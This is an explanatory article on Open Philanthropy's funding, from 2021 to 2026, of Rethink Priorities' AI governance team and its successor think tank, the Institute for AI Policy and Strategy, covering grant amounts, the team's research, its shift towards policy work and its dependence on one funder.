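# Open Philanthropy's funding of Rethink Priorities' AI governance team and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

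## Why Open Philanthropy paid for an AI governance team, 2020–2022

Between 2021 and 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid Rethink Priorities (RP), a research organisation, to build a team working on AI governance, roughly the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In 2023 the team became a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which Open Philanthropy has since supported with larger grants. The work initially had a narrower purpose, to help Open Philanthropy decide what else to fund.

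Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017. It investigates causes and recommends grants, and Tuna and Moskovitz have provided most of the money for these grants. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and had been funding AI safety work for ten years.

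RP is younger and much smaller. It started in 2018 and is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. In November 2021 it had 28 staff and expected to spend about $2.1 million that year. Animal welfare took up 61% of its research time, and longtermism, the concern with the very long-run future, took up 23%. RP classed its AI work under longtermism. It described itself as a research institute with its own agenda, a consultancy that takes commissions, and a think tank trying to inform public policy. The AI governance team started on the consultancy side.

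### Goals that might do harm

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, explained the programme to a general audience in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He opened with a precedent from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Its report, by Ash Carter and others, reached the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the case, which began with foundation-funded research, as an example of governance greatly reducing a danger from technology, though he did not think AI risks resembled loose warheads.

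Carter and his colleagues at least knew which direction was good: fewer unsecured weapons. Muehlhauser's trouble was that in AI he often did not.

He defined AI governance broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions, governmental or not, that will affect what AI does to society. Within that field, Open Philanthropy cared most about transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition covers any kind of system with an effect that large. In a worst case, even a few narrow systems could qualify, if the United States and Russia used them to automate key parts of nuclear command and accidentally started a large war as a result.

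A grantmaker cannot fund "a good outcome from transformative AI" directly, so it has to choose nearer aims that it hopes will lead there. Muehlhauser called these intermediate goals. For some of them, the funder is unsure both whether a grantee can achieve the goal and whether success would be good or bad. Muehlhauser called the second doubt sign uncertainty. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development towards states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Speeding up AI might make politics less zero-sum by increasing growth, but it would also leave less time to build and test safeguards.

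He used an example to show how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of producing that benefit, a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing nothing, it is still twice as likely to do good as harm. But its expected value halves to (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

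This matters to Open Philanthropy because it set a minimum for expected benefit per dollar, though it had not yet decided what the minimum should be for longtermist grants. Under its policy of "hits-based giving", it accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. That policy works well when the failed grants achieve nothing, and much less well when they backfire. Muehlhauser added that he ran into sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical work on making AI systems do what their designers want.

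Extending his example shows the case for buying research. If a study could show in advance whether the funder faced the harmful case, the funder would make the grant 80% of the time, at an expected cost of $800,000, and still get 40 units, or $20,000 each before paying for the study. The study would be worth buying for less than $1.2 million, the price at which the funder would do as well without it. A study that caught only half of the harmful cases would yield 30 units for an expected $900,000, and would be worth buying for less than $600,000. Real research rarely gives such clear answers, but a sound finding about regulation, for example, would bear on many grants.

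In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals, because its expectations about what would lead to what were still changing too fast, so it divided its funding. Some went to research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, and some to the few goals it already favoured, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. The rest went to building up the field and to training and advice for governments and companies. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that were motivated at least partly by AI governance, none of them to RP.

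### How hard the research looked

Muehlhauser wrote about the subject again in 2021, for readers who already knew effective altruism and speaking for himself rather than his employer. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with experienced people in the field and had found very little agreement about which were even net-positive. They did not agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought there was perhaps less consensus than a few years before.

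He wanted what he called strategic clarity, a well-founded view of which goals are worth pursuing, and he saw two obstacles to funding research that would provide it. Few people had both the longtermist outlook and the skills for the work, and it was difficult to define research projects that people without that outlook could do usefully. Several researchers, including him, had already tried to provide this clarity, without obvious success. The work had to be probably correct, convincing to other people, and thorough enough to act on, which he thought was a very hard combination to achieve.

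One commenter, who had helped governments plan for the long term, disagreed, arguing that the field had hardly tried and pointing to a lack of lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises and attempts to build consensus. Staff at several research groups had told the commenter that nobody was doing this kind of policy research. Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of it existed but was not public, and that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. Even the mild goal of making governments generally better informed about AI policy had doubters, some of whom thought it harmless but not very important.

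The reply is hard to assess from outside because the evidence for it was private. It also leaves unclear why Open Philanthropy paid for more research if earlier research had failed to persuade. This may be partly because research for a client has to convince fewer people. Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy could commit large sums to a goal without agreement among experts, as long as its own view was clear enough. He also suggested that researchers new to the field could take a more modest route, answering narrow questions that someone better placed had already identified as useful for decisions. Research commissioned by a grantmaker fits that description closely.

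At the end of June 2021 he argued for this arrangement. Open Philanthropy wanted more analysis than its staff could produce, but its needs changed too often for it to promise new employees years of the same kind of work. Consultancies could supply the extra analysis by serving many clients, and RP was his main example of one that already did. He was satisfied with RP's reports for Open Philanthropy on other subjects, and he thought that if the quality held up, he would want enough AI governance research from RP to keep more than ten people busy full-time. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Open Philanthropy already funded, did not meet this need because it seldom took commissions and wrote with academic journals in mind.

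Muehlhauser saw weaknesses in the model too. Outside researchers often lack the context to see what a client needs, and small misjudgements can make good work useless to the client. He also disliked the idea of a consultancy that depended on one client for over 90% of its work.

### The contract and the grant

The first agreement, from July 2021, was a $612,185 contract that Open Philanthropy recommended for research projects on AI governance, with Muehlhauser as the investigator. Open Philanthropy publicly explained the purpose in one sentence, saying that RP's research "may help inform our AI policy grantmaking strategy". Muehlhauser and RP's staff reviewed the page before it was published. Open Philanthropy does not usually publish pages for agreements with contractors, and it gave no reason for making an exception. It updated the amount in March 2022 without recording the earlier figure.

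The contract was a lot of money for RP. It would cover between four and five years of one new researcher's work, at about $130,000 a year with overheads. It was very little for Open Philanthropy, whose two chief executives, Karnofsky and Berger, reported more than $400 million in recommended grants for 2021 in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* and did not include the RP contract among the year's highlights in AI. They also planned to recommend roughly twice as much in 2022, and that growth made it more useful to know which goals were worth funding.

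The second payment was more than four times as large. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,728,319 over two years for RP "to expand its research on topics related to AI governance", and gave no further reason. The date comes from Open Philanthropy's page for a later, smaller grant. Good Ventures published the same text on its site. At RP's average cost, the money would pay for ten or eleven researchers for both years, which is close to the number Muehlhauser had said he could keep busy. Neither funder published a budget, so this may be a coincidence.

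The wording of the 2022 grant, unlike that of the contract, doesn't tie the research to Open Philanthropy's own decisions, but two sentences are too little evidence of a change of purpose. Rethink Priorities' statements to its supporters between the two agreements are a better guide. In November 2021 it announced that its longtermism work in 2022 would centre on setting up a team of permanent staff and temporary fellows "tackling AI governance projects on behalf of Open Philanthropy". It also wrote in the same plan that the team's research would inform Open Philanthropy's strategy and that the team would concentrate on finding good giving opportunities. So a few months before the large grant, Rethink Priorities, at least, understood itself to be working for Open Philanthropy.

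### Judging research that only the funder uses

If a funder buys research to guide its own grants, the first test of that research is whether the grants changed. Research can pass this test even if no government has heard of it. Almost nobody but Open Philanthropy could apply the test here, because its staff knew what they had believed before reading a report and what they did afterwards.

Some of the best results would be invisible to outsiders. In the extended version of Muehlhauser's example, all of the gain comes from grants the funder decides not to make, and grantmakers do not publish pages for grants they have dropped. If research did lead to a new grant, an outsider would need to know that Open Philanthropy would not have made it anyway to credit the research. The research itself might also stay private. In a public question-and-answer session that Rethink Priorities hosted that month,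 its staff explained that more and more of their work was for particular decision-makers, whose priorities partly determined whether it was published. The team did publish some of its work on the original problem, including a later survey of people in the field about intermediate goals.

RP acknowledged that its effect on the world was hard to determine because it was usually a step or two away from direct work. In autumn 2021 it interviewed leaders and decision-makers at organisations that used its research or that it hoped would do so. It concluded that it had improved at least one important decision for about half of them, that it was too early to tell for a quarter, and that it had not been useful in the way it had hoped for the remaining quarter. Some told RP that it spent a lot of time on analysis that did not matter to any particular decision. These findings are unflattering enough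 to be credible, but they are RP's own tentative reading of confidential conversations, and they cover all of its fields together, so they cannot show whether the AI governance work was useful to Open Philanthropy.

RP also told donors in 2021 that it wanted money from outside its main funders, partly in case one of them changed direction and partly so that it could pursue its own research agenda without fear of losing support. That worry applied especially to the new team, because its funder was also its client.

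The larger grant of March 2022 is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy, the only party able to judge the team's work, was satisfied with it. Muehlhauser had wanted a team of about that size before the contract began, and the team had had little time to prove itself. Four months into the contract, Rethink Priorities was still recruiting for the team, and the two researchers it then listed under AI governance also covered other subjects. Michael Aird worked on nuclear war and Linch Zhang on forecasting.

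## From advising the funder to advising governments, 2022–2023

The team formed around the end of 2021 and had grown to 12 people by November 2022, counting temporary fellows, contractors and a research assistant. RP as a whole hired 32 people in 2022 and expected to spend about $7.5 million, more than three times its 2021 budget. Kieran Greig (2022) told RP's supporters in *Rethink Priorities' 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* that "influencing Open Phil was the most frequently pursued impact channel" across the organisation that year.

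That remark covers all of RP's subjects, and global health probably accounts for much of it. RP did about a third of its roughly 60 pieces of research on commission, and Open Philanthropy commissioned 12 reports on global health and development alone. Greig could also give examples of how Open Philanthropy had used that research. For example, it had recommended that GiveWell add weather forecasts to a study of digital advice for farmers, and was willing to pay for the addition. For AI governance, Greig reported only a hope that a survey the team was running would influence Open Philanthropy's grants once it came out. RP's own review of the year mentions no AI grant that the team changed, but the team was barely a year old, so the lack of examples is little evidence against its work.

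Much of the commissioned work stayed private. RP kept some longtermist research unpublished because it might help someone do harm, and some because staff had done it quickly for one purpose and saw little point in rewriting it for the public. When a reader asked for examples, Greig listed finished reports for global health and projects still under way for AI governance. The AI projects included a database of policies the US government could adopt, a study of whether the United States and China could agree on safety measures, and research on ways to monitor or restrict the use of AI chips. The team was also writing a report to persuade mainstream companies and policymakers to take AI accidents seriously, with 15 to 20 measures they could use.

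Few of these projects seem meant only to advise a grantmaker. For example, a funder or a congressional office could use a database of policies to decide what to support.

RP's plans were moving in the same direction. In 2021 it had promised a team that would work on behalf of Open Philanthropy. For 2023 it expected Open Philanthropy, other organisations and its own judgment to jointly guide the team's priorities, and it thought much of its longtermist work from 2022 might have an impact by informing policy. RP was also motivated by a concern unrelated to AI, that its impact would suffer badly if a dominant funder did not change its decisions in response to the research. Greig published the plan on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the team had begun to look beyond Open Philanthropy before the surge of political interest in AI.

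### Asking the field which goals to fund

The best-documented work Open Philanthropy commissioned from the team was a survey on intermediate goals, the problem Muehlhauser had set out in 2020. Muehlhauser helped develop the survey. In October and November 2022 the team sent it to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied.

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (Michael Aird and Max Räuker, 2023) describes a survey built around a list of 53 possible goals. Respondents had to say how they would feel about funding going to each goal, and they could suggest others. Further questions covered the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, when transformative AI would arrive, and each respondent's "theory of victory", meaning the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and get good outcomes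 that last. The survey used an example from global health to show how specific a goal should be. Developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines would count, because it is narrower than improving health and broader than any single project.

The team asked about funding, which is what a grantmaker has to decide. It also gave respondents a chance to object to goals they thought would backfire. A funder cannot establish from a poll that a goal would do harm, but learning that people who know the field expect harm is a good reason to reconsider before paying for it.

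The choice of respondents limits how much the answers can be relied on. The respondents came from a small community with a shared outlook, so agreement among them might reflect common assumptions. Some presumably worked on the goals they were judging, or hoped for money from the client. More than half of the people the team approached did not answer, and they may have held different views.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum much used by people who worry about AI risk, later argued that work on which intermediate goals to pursue could be valuable, but that a survey was the wrong way to do it. The commenter thought researchers should start from an end goal, such as humanity surviving AI, and reason backwards to what would have to happen first. They should also attack their own ideas, identify the main barriers and collect information about the available options. This might turn up goals and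 obstacles that nobody had thought of. The commenter allowed that a survey could create common knowledge of what people in the field believe, but regarded this as a different task from working out the answer.

This is a sound objection to reading the survey as a ranking of goals by merit. If the respondents had not worked out whether a goal was good, averaging their opinions would not settle the question. But Aird and Räuker claimed less. They hoped the results would widen the range of options people considered, help readers judge how much to focus on each goal, and direct further research. The first and third aims fit well with the commenter's method, since someone reasoning back from an end goal still needs candidates to test. The objection applies more to the second, because readers who use the answers to set their priorities are relying on the field's existing opinions. In 2021 a critic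 had told Muehlhauser that the field lacked even a list of plausible goals, and the survey did at least supply one.

The March 2023 announcement contained no results. Readers, including those on Rethink Priorities' own site, had to request access to a folder with a summary, and RP expected them to follow a policy on sharing what they found there. When someone asked why the findings were not in the post, another reader replied that the report explained the reasons. Aird later wrote that he had approved every request, generally within 24 hours. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, though the sharing policy still applied. He said he did this because his sense of the risks and benefits had changed and because the folder had apparently reached the maximum number of people with whom he could share it individually. The second reason suggests that a fair number of people read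 the summary, but it is not evidence that the summary influenced them.

By then the survey was also partly out of date. Respondents had answered before ChatGPT came out, and a member of the Rethink Priorities team acknowledged on LessWrong that later events had opened up policy options that the survey left out. The same person still thought it was a good second-level introduction to the field, and knew of two training programmes that had put it on their reading lists. Helping to train newcomers was useful, but it was far from the result Greig had hoped for.

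### Bringing the experts together

The team had also collected expert opinion in person. In September 2022 it ran the Long-term AI Strategy Retreat for about 35 researchers and practitioners. It surveyed them beforehand, held seminars to give them a common background, and did research to clarify the main strategic ideas. At the end, it surveyed them on about 30 strategic topics. Attendees on average rated the retreat as many times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done, and wanted another within six to twelve months. Greig also reported that attendees had formed discussion groups and that the team had begun sharing anonymised notes with people who had not attended.

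The attendees had chosen to come and had just spent several days with colleagues, so their ratings are better evidence that they enjoyed the retreat than that it improved anyone's strategy. The discussion groups are slightly stronger evidence, because they took effort after the event.

Open Philanthropy separately recommended $302,390 for RP to hold an in-person workshop for professionals working on AI governance. Its one-sentence explanation does not name the event, so the money could have been for the 2022 retreat or for one of the gatherings the team was organising for 2023. The sum was about half the size of the original research contract, and would come to more than $8,600 a person for an event the size of the retreat.

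### How language models spread

Some of the team's published research also started from a strategic question but ended up closer to policy. Ben Cottier, a fellow on the team, wanted to know how quickly an advance by one AI developer reaches others. That speed affects how many organisations might be able to build transformative AI, how far ahead the leader would be, and how hard they would compete. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Cottier studied nine language models, beginning with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Seven met a definition of "GPT-3-like" that required a similar design and purpose and at least equal ability. The other two were clearly weaker.

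For each model, Cottier collected public information on its developer, cost and team size, and traced what had helped or slowed its development. About 30 experts contributed through interviews or emails. Roughly 17 had experience building large language models, and 13 came from AI governance. The project took around 500 hours.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. A deliberate and successful replication took 23 months, ending with Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering skills. Data and algorithms mattered less, because data was much cheaper and developers had published most of the important insights. The leading laboratories were an exception, since Google and DeepMind already had the computers and engineers but didn't know how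 useful such models would be until they saw GPT-3.

The finding was a reason to work on chips, since governments can restrict hardware more easily than ideas. Cottier judged computing power the best input to focus on for limiting dangerous AI progress. Running a model at the largest practical scale would cost only about a fifth as much in computing as developing it (90% confidence interval 10% to 68%), so Cottier thought controls should target development rather than use.

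The same study gives a reason for caution about this strategy. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later. Better chips explain part of the fall. A cost that falls sevenfold in two years may delay others but will not keep them out for long, unless each new generation of models costs much more to train than the last. Cottier expected computing power to remain crucial, and added that if it became less of a barrier, developers' security and their decisions about what to publish would matter more.

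Cottier acknowledged that many of the estimates spanned a factor of ten, that the cases all came from one narrow area of AI, and that Aird, who reviewed the whole series, was not an expert in the topic. It was also Cottier's first major project in AI governance. The descriptions of what happened between 2020 and 2022 are therefore more reliable than the advice drawn from them. Cottier thanked Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for feedback, but there is no public sign that the research led to a grant.

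In April 2023 Open Philanthropy funded more work on chips, recommending $154,801 for RP's research on AI governance "with a focus on hardware security features". At RP's average cost, this would pay one researcher for about 14 months. By June, team member Onni Aarne was studying hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip that could restrict dangerous uses or let a developer prove claims about its systems. This subject closely matches the grant's, though Open Philanthropy did not name a researcher. Unlike the 2021 contract, neither this grant nor the workshop grant came with a statement that the work would inform Open Philanthropy's own strategy.

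### The change of course in June 2023

Aird, who by then co-led the team, explained its new direction in June 2023. It had 11 staff and had narrowed its work to four subjects, most of which it had taken up only that spring:

- Compute governance, meaning policy that works through the chips and data centres used for AI. The team wanted to know what existing US export controls were doing and which changes to them would help.
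- China, including relations with the West over AI. One question was how best to hold unofficial talks between experts when governments are not negotiating.
- Laboratory governance, where the team planned to publish new recommendations for AI companies every two to four weeks. Each would come in tiers, with cheap measures to adopt at once and costlier ones to adopt if risks passed a certain threshold.
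- US regulation, where three staff would first advise contacts in think tanks, technical organisations and government.

It also wanted shorter projects and quick briefings. Aird thought that, compared with 2022, the team should work more on government and less on companies, and pay more attention to ordinary domestic regulation as well as national security policy. He also thought it should do more to promote particular proposals and, at least for some months, less to improve strategic clarity.

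His reasons were mostly about timing. Public and official concern about AI had grown faster than expected, and major regulation that would reduce large risks now looked more achievable. Opportunities to influence policy had opened in all four subjects. The field was also changing so quickly that strategic research went out of date sooner. He wrote that decision-makers wanted more from the team than its staff could supply, but he gave no figures and was inviting new funding at the time.

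The field had not necessarily worked out which goals were good. In 2020 Muehlhauser had given tighter regulation as an example of a goal that might backfire. By 2023 US regulation was one of the team's four subjects, but Aird did not claim that anyone had settled the question. He warned readers that he had written quickly and left out most of the reasoning.

There is still a good argument for acting before the research is finished. In Muehlhauser's example, the risky grant was worth 20 units if made blindly and 40 after a study that ruled out the harmful case. If the opportunity has a probability *p* of disappearing during the study, the value of waiting falls to 40 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 20 only if *p* is below one half. If the study catches only half of the harmful cases, the value is 30 × (1 − *p*), and *p* must be below one third. Including the cost of the research would lower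 both limits. So the change of course was reasonable if the opportunities in 2023 were likely to disappear soon or if strategic research could rarely detect a harmful policy. Aird asserted something close to the first condition, and the lack of agreement after years of effort lends some support to the second.

Muehlhauser had also allowed for a change like this. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he expected greater clarity to come partly from research and partly from "just seeing how things play out in the world". By mid-2023, events had shown a good deal about which governments would act and what they might consider, but much less about whether their actions would help.

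The team kept some of its older work. Aird described most of the changes as small or moderate, expected to spend more effort on finding the best proposals than on promoting them, and thought the team might return to strategic questions if fewer opportunities were open. Some of the new work was also less likely to backfire than broad regulation. For example, a company seems unlikely to make the world more dangerous by monitoring its models after release.

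The plan for the team's database of US policy proposals changed slightly, in a way that fits the new direction. In November 2022 the team planned to record how much agreement each proposal had "within longtermist circles". By June 2023 the description no longer mentioned this and listed feasibility instead. A grantmaker unsure which goals are good would want to know how much its advisers agree, while someone drafting a bill would care more about whether it could pass.

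Promoting proposals also changed the team's incentives. A consultant who tells a funder that a goal is harmful has done the job well, but a group known in Washington for a proposal has something to lose by finding fault with it. In June 2023 the team was not yet known there for a proposal. Its staff on US regulation planned to spend the next three months working mainly through others who had the connections and "mainstream credibility" to influence policy directly. Aird wanted the team to build a stronger reputation of its own outside its existing network.

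## The new institute and its larger grants, 2023–2026

The team took a new name a few months after Aird set out its change of course. Rethink Priorities announced the launch of IAPS in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The institute began publishing research in late September 2023, according to Matsakis's (2023) Semafor article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. It was one of several well-funded AI policy groups that had appeared in Washington within a few months, most of them linked to effective altruism.

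At its launch, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) said its mission was to reduce risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI by doing research that led to concrete recommendations and by improving coordination and recruitment in the field. In June, Rethink Priorities (2023) had described the same team as working to reduce "catastrophic" risks. The new mission statement omitted "catastrophic", perhaps because IAPS now wanted a wider audience. But three years later IAPS was still looking for researchers who could reason about catastrophic risks, including loss of control over AI.

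Three of Aird's four subjects became teams. The regulation team worked on US standards and legislation, including how an agency for advanced AI should operate and how it could change its rules quickly while keeping them well informed. It looked for lessons in the regulation of other industries. The compute governance team continued working on US export controls on chips. The third team covered China and international governance, including possible international arrangements for the most capable AI systems. The fourth subject, laboratory governance, did not get a team. That may have been a late decision, since the launch statement lists three teams and then refers to "the above four areas".

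### A think tank inside a charity

IAPS was part of RP, although Matsakis described it as an organisation that RP was funding. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives money for a project and is legally responsible for it. The project can have its own name, leaders and research agenda without registering as a charity. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said on its governance page that it was accountable to RP's board and that RP's operations department handled its operational needs. Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025) shows that RP also provided the staff's benefits.

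From 2024, Open Philanthropy's grant pages name IAPS as the recipient and do not mention RP, which can obscure the arrangement between them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, shows it more clearly. Its grant list for 2024 and 2025 names IAPS as the organisation the grants are meant to support and RP as the charity that receives the money.

The governance page still placed IAPS under RP's board in April 2026, but IAPS had already announced plans to leave. Its January job advertisement, *Finance Manager* (2026), gave summer 2026 as the separation date. IAPS wanted legal entities in both the United States and Britain so that it could hire staff and sponsor visas in each country. The finance manager would be its first dedicated finance employee, and RP's finance team would help with the move.

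The institute has probably separated from RP. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list gives the receiving charity for 2026 as "Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Inc.", so a separate corporation exists. Two job advertisements from August and September 2026, *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* and *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, do not mention RP as sponsor, although the January one did. However, neither organisation seems to have announced that the move is complete. Other groups have made the same change, including Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and received a grant through RP in 2024 and one through its own corporation in 2026.

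### The grants

Open Philanthropy's first grant to the institute under its new name, in January 2024, was $2,916,898 for staff salaries and other operational costs, including training researchers. By July the amount had risen by $94,997, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024), which does not explain the increase. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended another $828,049 for the same purposes. The largest grant came a year later and provided $11,510,081 over two years for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025).

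| Date | Recipient | Amount | Published purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | RP | $612,185 | Contract for research projects on AI governance |
| March 2022 | RP | $2,728,319 | Expanding research on AI governance, over two years |
| 2023 | RP | $302,390 | Workshop for AI governance professionals |
| April 2023 | RP | $154,801 | AI governance research focused on hardware security features |
| January 2024 | IAPS | $3,011,895 | Salaries and other operational costs |
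| April 2024 | IAPS | $828,049 | Salaries and other operational costs |
| April 2025 | IAPS | $11,510,081 | General support, over two years |
| **Total** | | **$19,147,720** | |

Of this total, $3,797,695 was for RP's team and $15,350,025 for IAPS. The table leaves out a 2024 grant of $2,100,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended to RP for IAPS and five other programmes, on subjects ranging from animal welfare to surveys. Open Philanthropy did not publish the split. An equal split would have given IAPS $350,000, and counting the whole grant would raise the total by only about 11%.

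The 2025 grant was one and a half times as large as all the earlier grants combined. It provided about $5.76 million a year, compared with $1.36 million a year under the 2022 grant. Part of the increase came earlier, with the two 2024 grants to IAPS. Their lengths aren't published, but if they were meant to last until April 2025, they provided roughly $3.1 million a year.

The institute used this money to grow quickly from the 11 staff it had in June 2023. In 2025 it hired ten people and selected 29 fellows for a training programme, according to its *IAPS 2025 Year in Review* (2025). That year Jenny Marron, who had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, became executive director, and co-founder Peter Wildeford became chief strategy officer, the institute announced. It expected a budget of about $10 million for 2026 and about 50 staff by the end of that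 year. By August it had a 45-seat office in Washington and planned to double the size of the fellowship and start at least two more programmes.

This forecast implies a cost of roughly $200,000 per person, so the 2025 grant would pay for about 29 people. That is many more than the ten or so Muehlhauser had imagined in 2021, but the grant would not cover everything IAPS planned to do in 2026.

### What the grant pages explain

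The stated purposes of the main grants became broader as the grants grew, from research for Open Philanthropy's own use in 2021 to general support for IAPS in 2025. This is natural for a funder that moves from buying reports to supporting an institution. It also makes it harder to judge a grant's success by its stated purpose, since almost any reasonable use of the money would count as general support.

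On its grant pages from 2024 and 2025, Open Philanthropy describes IAPS in one sentence as a think tank working on AI policy and standards, compute governance and international governance. It places the grants within its work on risks from advanced AI, and it mentions earlier support on the pages from April 2024 and April 2025. It does not explain on any of these pages why it gave $11.5 million rather than $5 million, forecast what IAPS would achieve with the money, or assess what the previous $7.6 million had achieved.

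The pages for the IAPS grants also leave out who investigated them. The 2021 page named Muehlhauser. Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center* reproduces another page that named him, for a $291,214 grant to the Wilson Center, a policy forum, to try out a training programme on AI policy. That page did not make a case for its grant either. Without a name, it is harder to know whose judgment lay behind the IAPS grants, but the older pages did not explain much about the investigator's judgment.

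Open Philanthropy also wrote short descriptions of grants to other recipients, and their length evidently had little to do with the amount of money. It used one sentence for a $739,866 gift to the University of California, Berkeley, for a test of AI systems' software engineering, and one for a £33,000 grant for a diplomatic event on biological weapons. The 2025 grant to IAPS was about 265 times as large as the £33,000 grant and got three sentences.

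Even where a grant page is short, Open Philanthropy may have had detailed private reasons for the grant. There are fair arguments for keeping some of them private, since writing for the public takes staff time and a frank account of a think tank's political prospects could help its opponents. Those arguments are weaker once a grant has ended, when Open Philanthropy could publish what it had expected and how the results compared, without sensitive details. Without that comparison, the growth in funding is only indirect evidence of success, since Open Philanthropy might have paid more because AI policy had become more urgent or because few other organisations could use the money.

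### Independence from companies and from donors

IAPS relies on charitable foundations and individual donors. It does not accept money from for-profit organisations, or any other money that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. The ban on corporate money matters because chipmakers and AI developers could gain or lose a great deal from the export controls and regulations that IAPS studies. The ban does not automatically exclude donors who own shares in such companies, so IAPS would have to decide whether their money threatened its independence.

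The policy also does not limit how much may come from one source, and Open Philanthropy has been by far the largest known funder. The main alternative in the public record is the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, it describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning it organises applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give. It recommended $402,000 for RP's AI governance team in the second half of 2023 and $183,000 for IAPS in 2024. In 2025 it recommended $272,000, with a further $300,000 listed separately. All of this money was from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

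Little of the $475,000 that the fund recommended in 2026 was outside support. Tallinn gave $10,000, and the other $465,000 came from Moskovitz, who is Open Philanthropy's main donor along with his wife, Cari Tuna. The fund's recommendations and Open Philanthropy's grants total about $20.8 million since 2021, and Tallinn accounts for less than 6% of that. Counting only these grants, IAPS depends on one couple for more than 90% of its money, the level of dependence that Muehlhauser had disliked in a consultancy.

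IAPS's actual income is probably more varied. The 2025 Open Philanthropy grant and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendation cover about $6.2 million of the $10 million IAPS expected to spend in 2026. The remaining $3.8 million would have to come from other donors, savings or unpublished grants. Open Philanthropy's share of the budget may therefore be nearer 60% than 90%, but losing that much would still force IAPS to shrink drastically.

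In 2023, Matsakis raised a different concern about the range of views reaching lawmakers. She wrote that IAPS and similar groups might disagree on details but shared a tradition mainly concerned with AI displacing humans as the most powerful entities on Earth. She thought there were good arguments against making that the main focus of AI policy, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside "this bubble". A person familiar with the matter told her that IAPS had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, a prominent think tank that had also received money from Open Philanthropy. Neither organisation replied to her requests for comment.

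Think tanks often coordinate, and one anonymous source is weak evidence that this case was unusual. The point about the range of views is harder to dismiss, because a lawmaker may mistake agreement among groups with the same funder for independent confirmation. More money from Tallinn would make IAPS less vulnerable if Open Philanthropy withdrew, but it would do little about this problem, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund also aims to improve humanity's long-term prospects. A donor with different priorities would help more, if one wanted to pay for this research.

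None of this means that Open Philanthropy dictates IAPS's conclusions. The team was worried about catastrophic risks before it took its new name or received the larger grants, and a funder that chooses people who already share its concerns has little need to instruct them. General support also leaves IAPS free to choose its projects. Pressure is more likely to come at renewal, when staff know they need the funder's approval. The 2025 grant should run out around April 2027, and Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, does not appear to have published a successor grant.

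## What the institute produced and what came of it

RP spent about $1.5 million on the IAPS programme in 2023, according to Impala's profile *Rethink Priorities*, which reproduces text from the charity's annual tax filing. At RP's average cost per person, that would pay for a staff of eleven or twelve, about the size of the team at the time.

Much of the year's output was joint work, so IAPS's own contribution is hard to isolate. For example, the team worked with GovAI on the risks and benefits of releasing powerful models openly, and on international dialogues about AI safety. RP also listed *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Ashwin Acharya of IAPS was one of its 24 authors. The paper would probably have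 attracted attention without him, since Bengio and Hinton were among the best-known scientists in the field.

Three pieces of research from this period are easier to attribute. One was about AI companies, and the other two were about chips.

### When a released model proves dangerous

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of IAPS asked what a developer should do if its safety checks miss a danger that it discovers only after releasing a model. They adapted the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, and called the possible responses "deployment corrections". A developer could block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, switch off a feature, forbid a particular use or withdraw the model.

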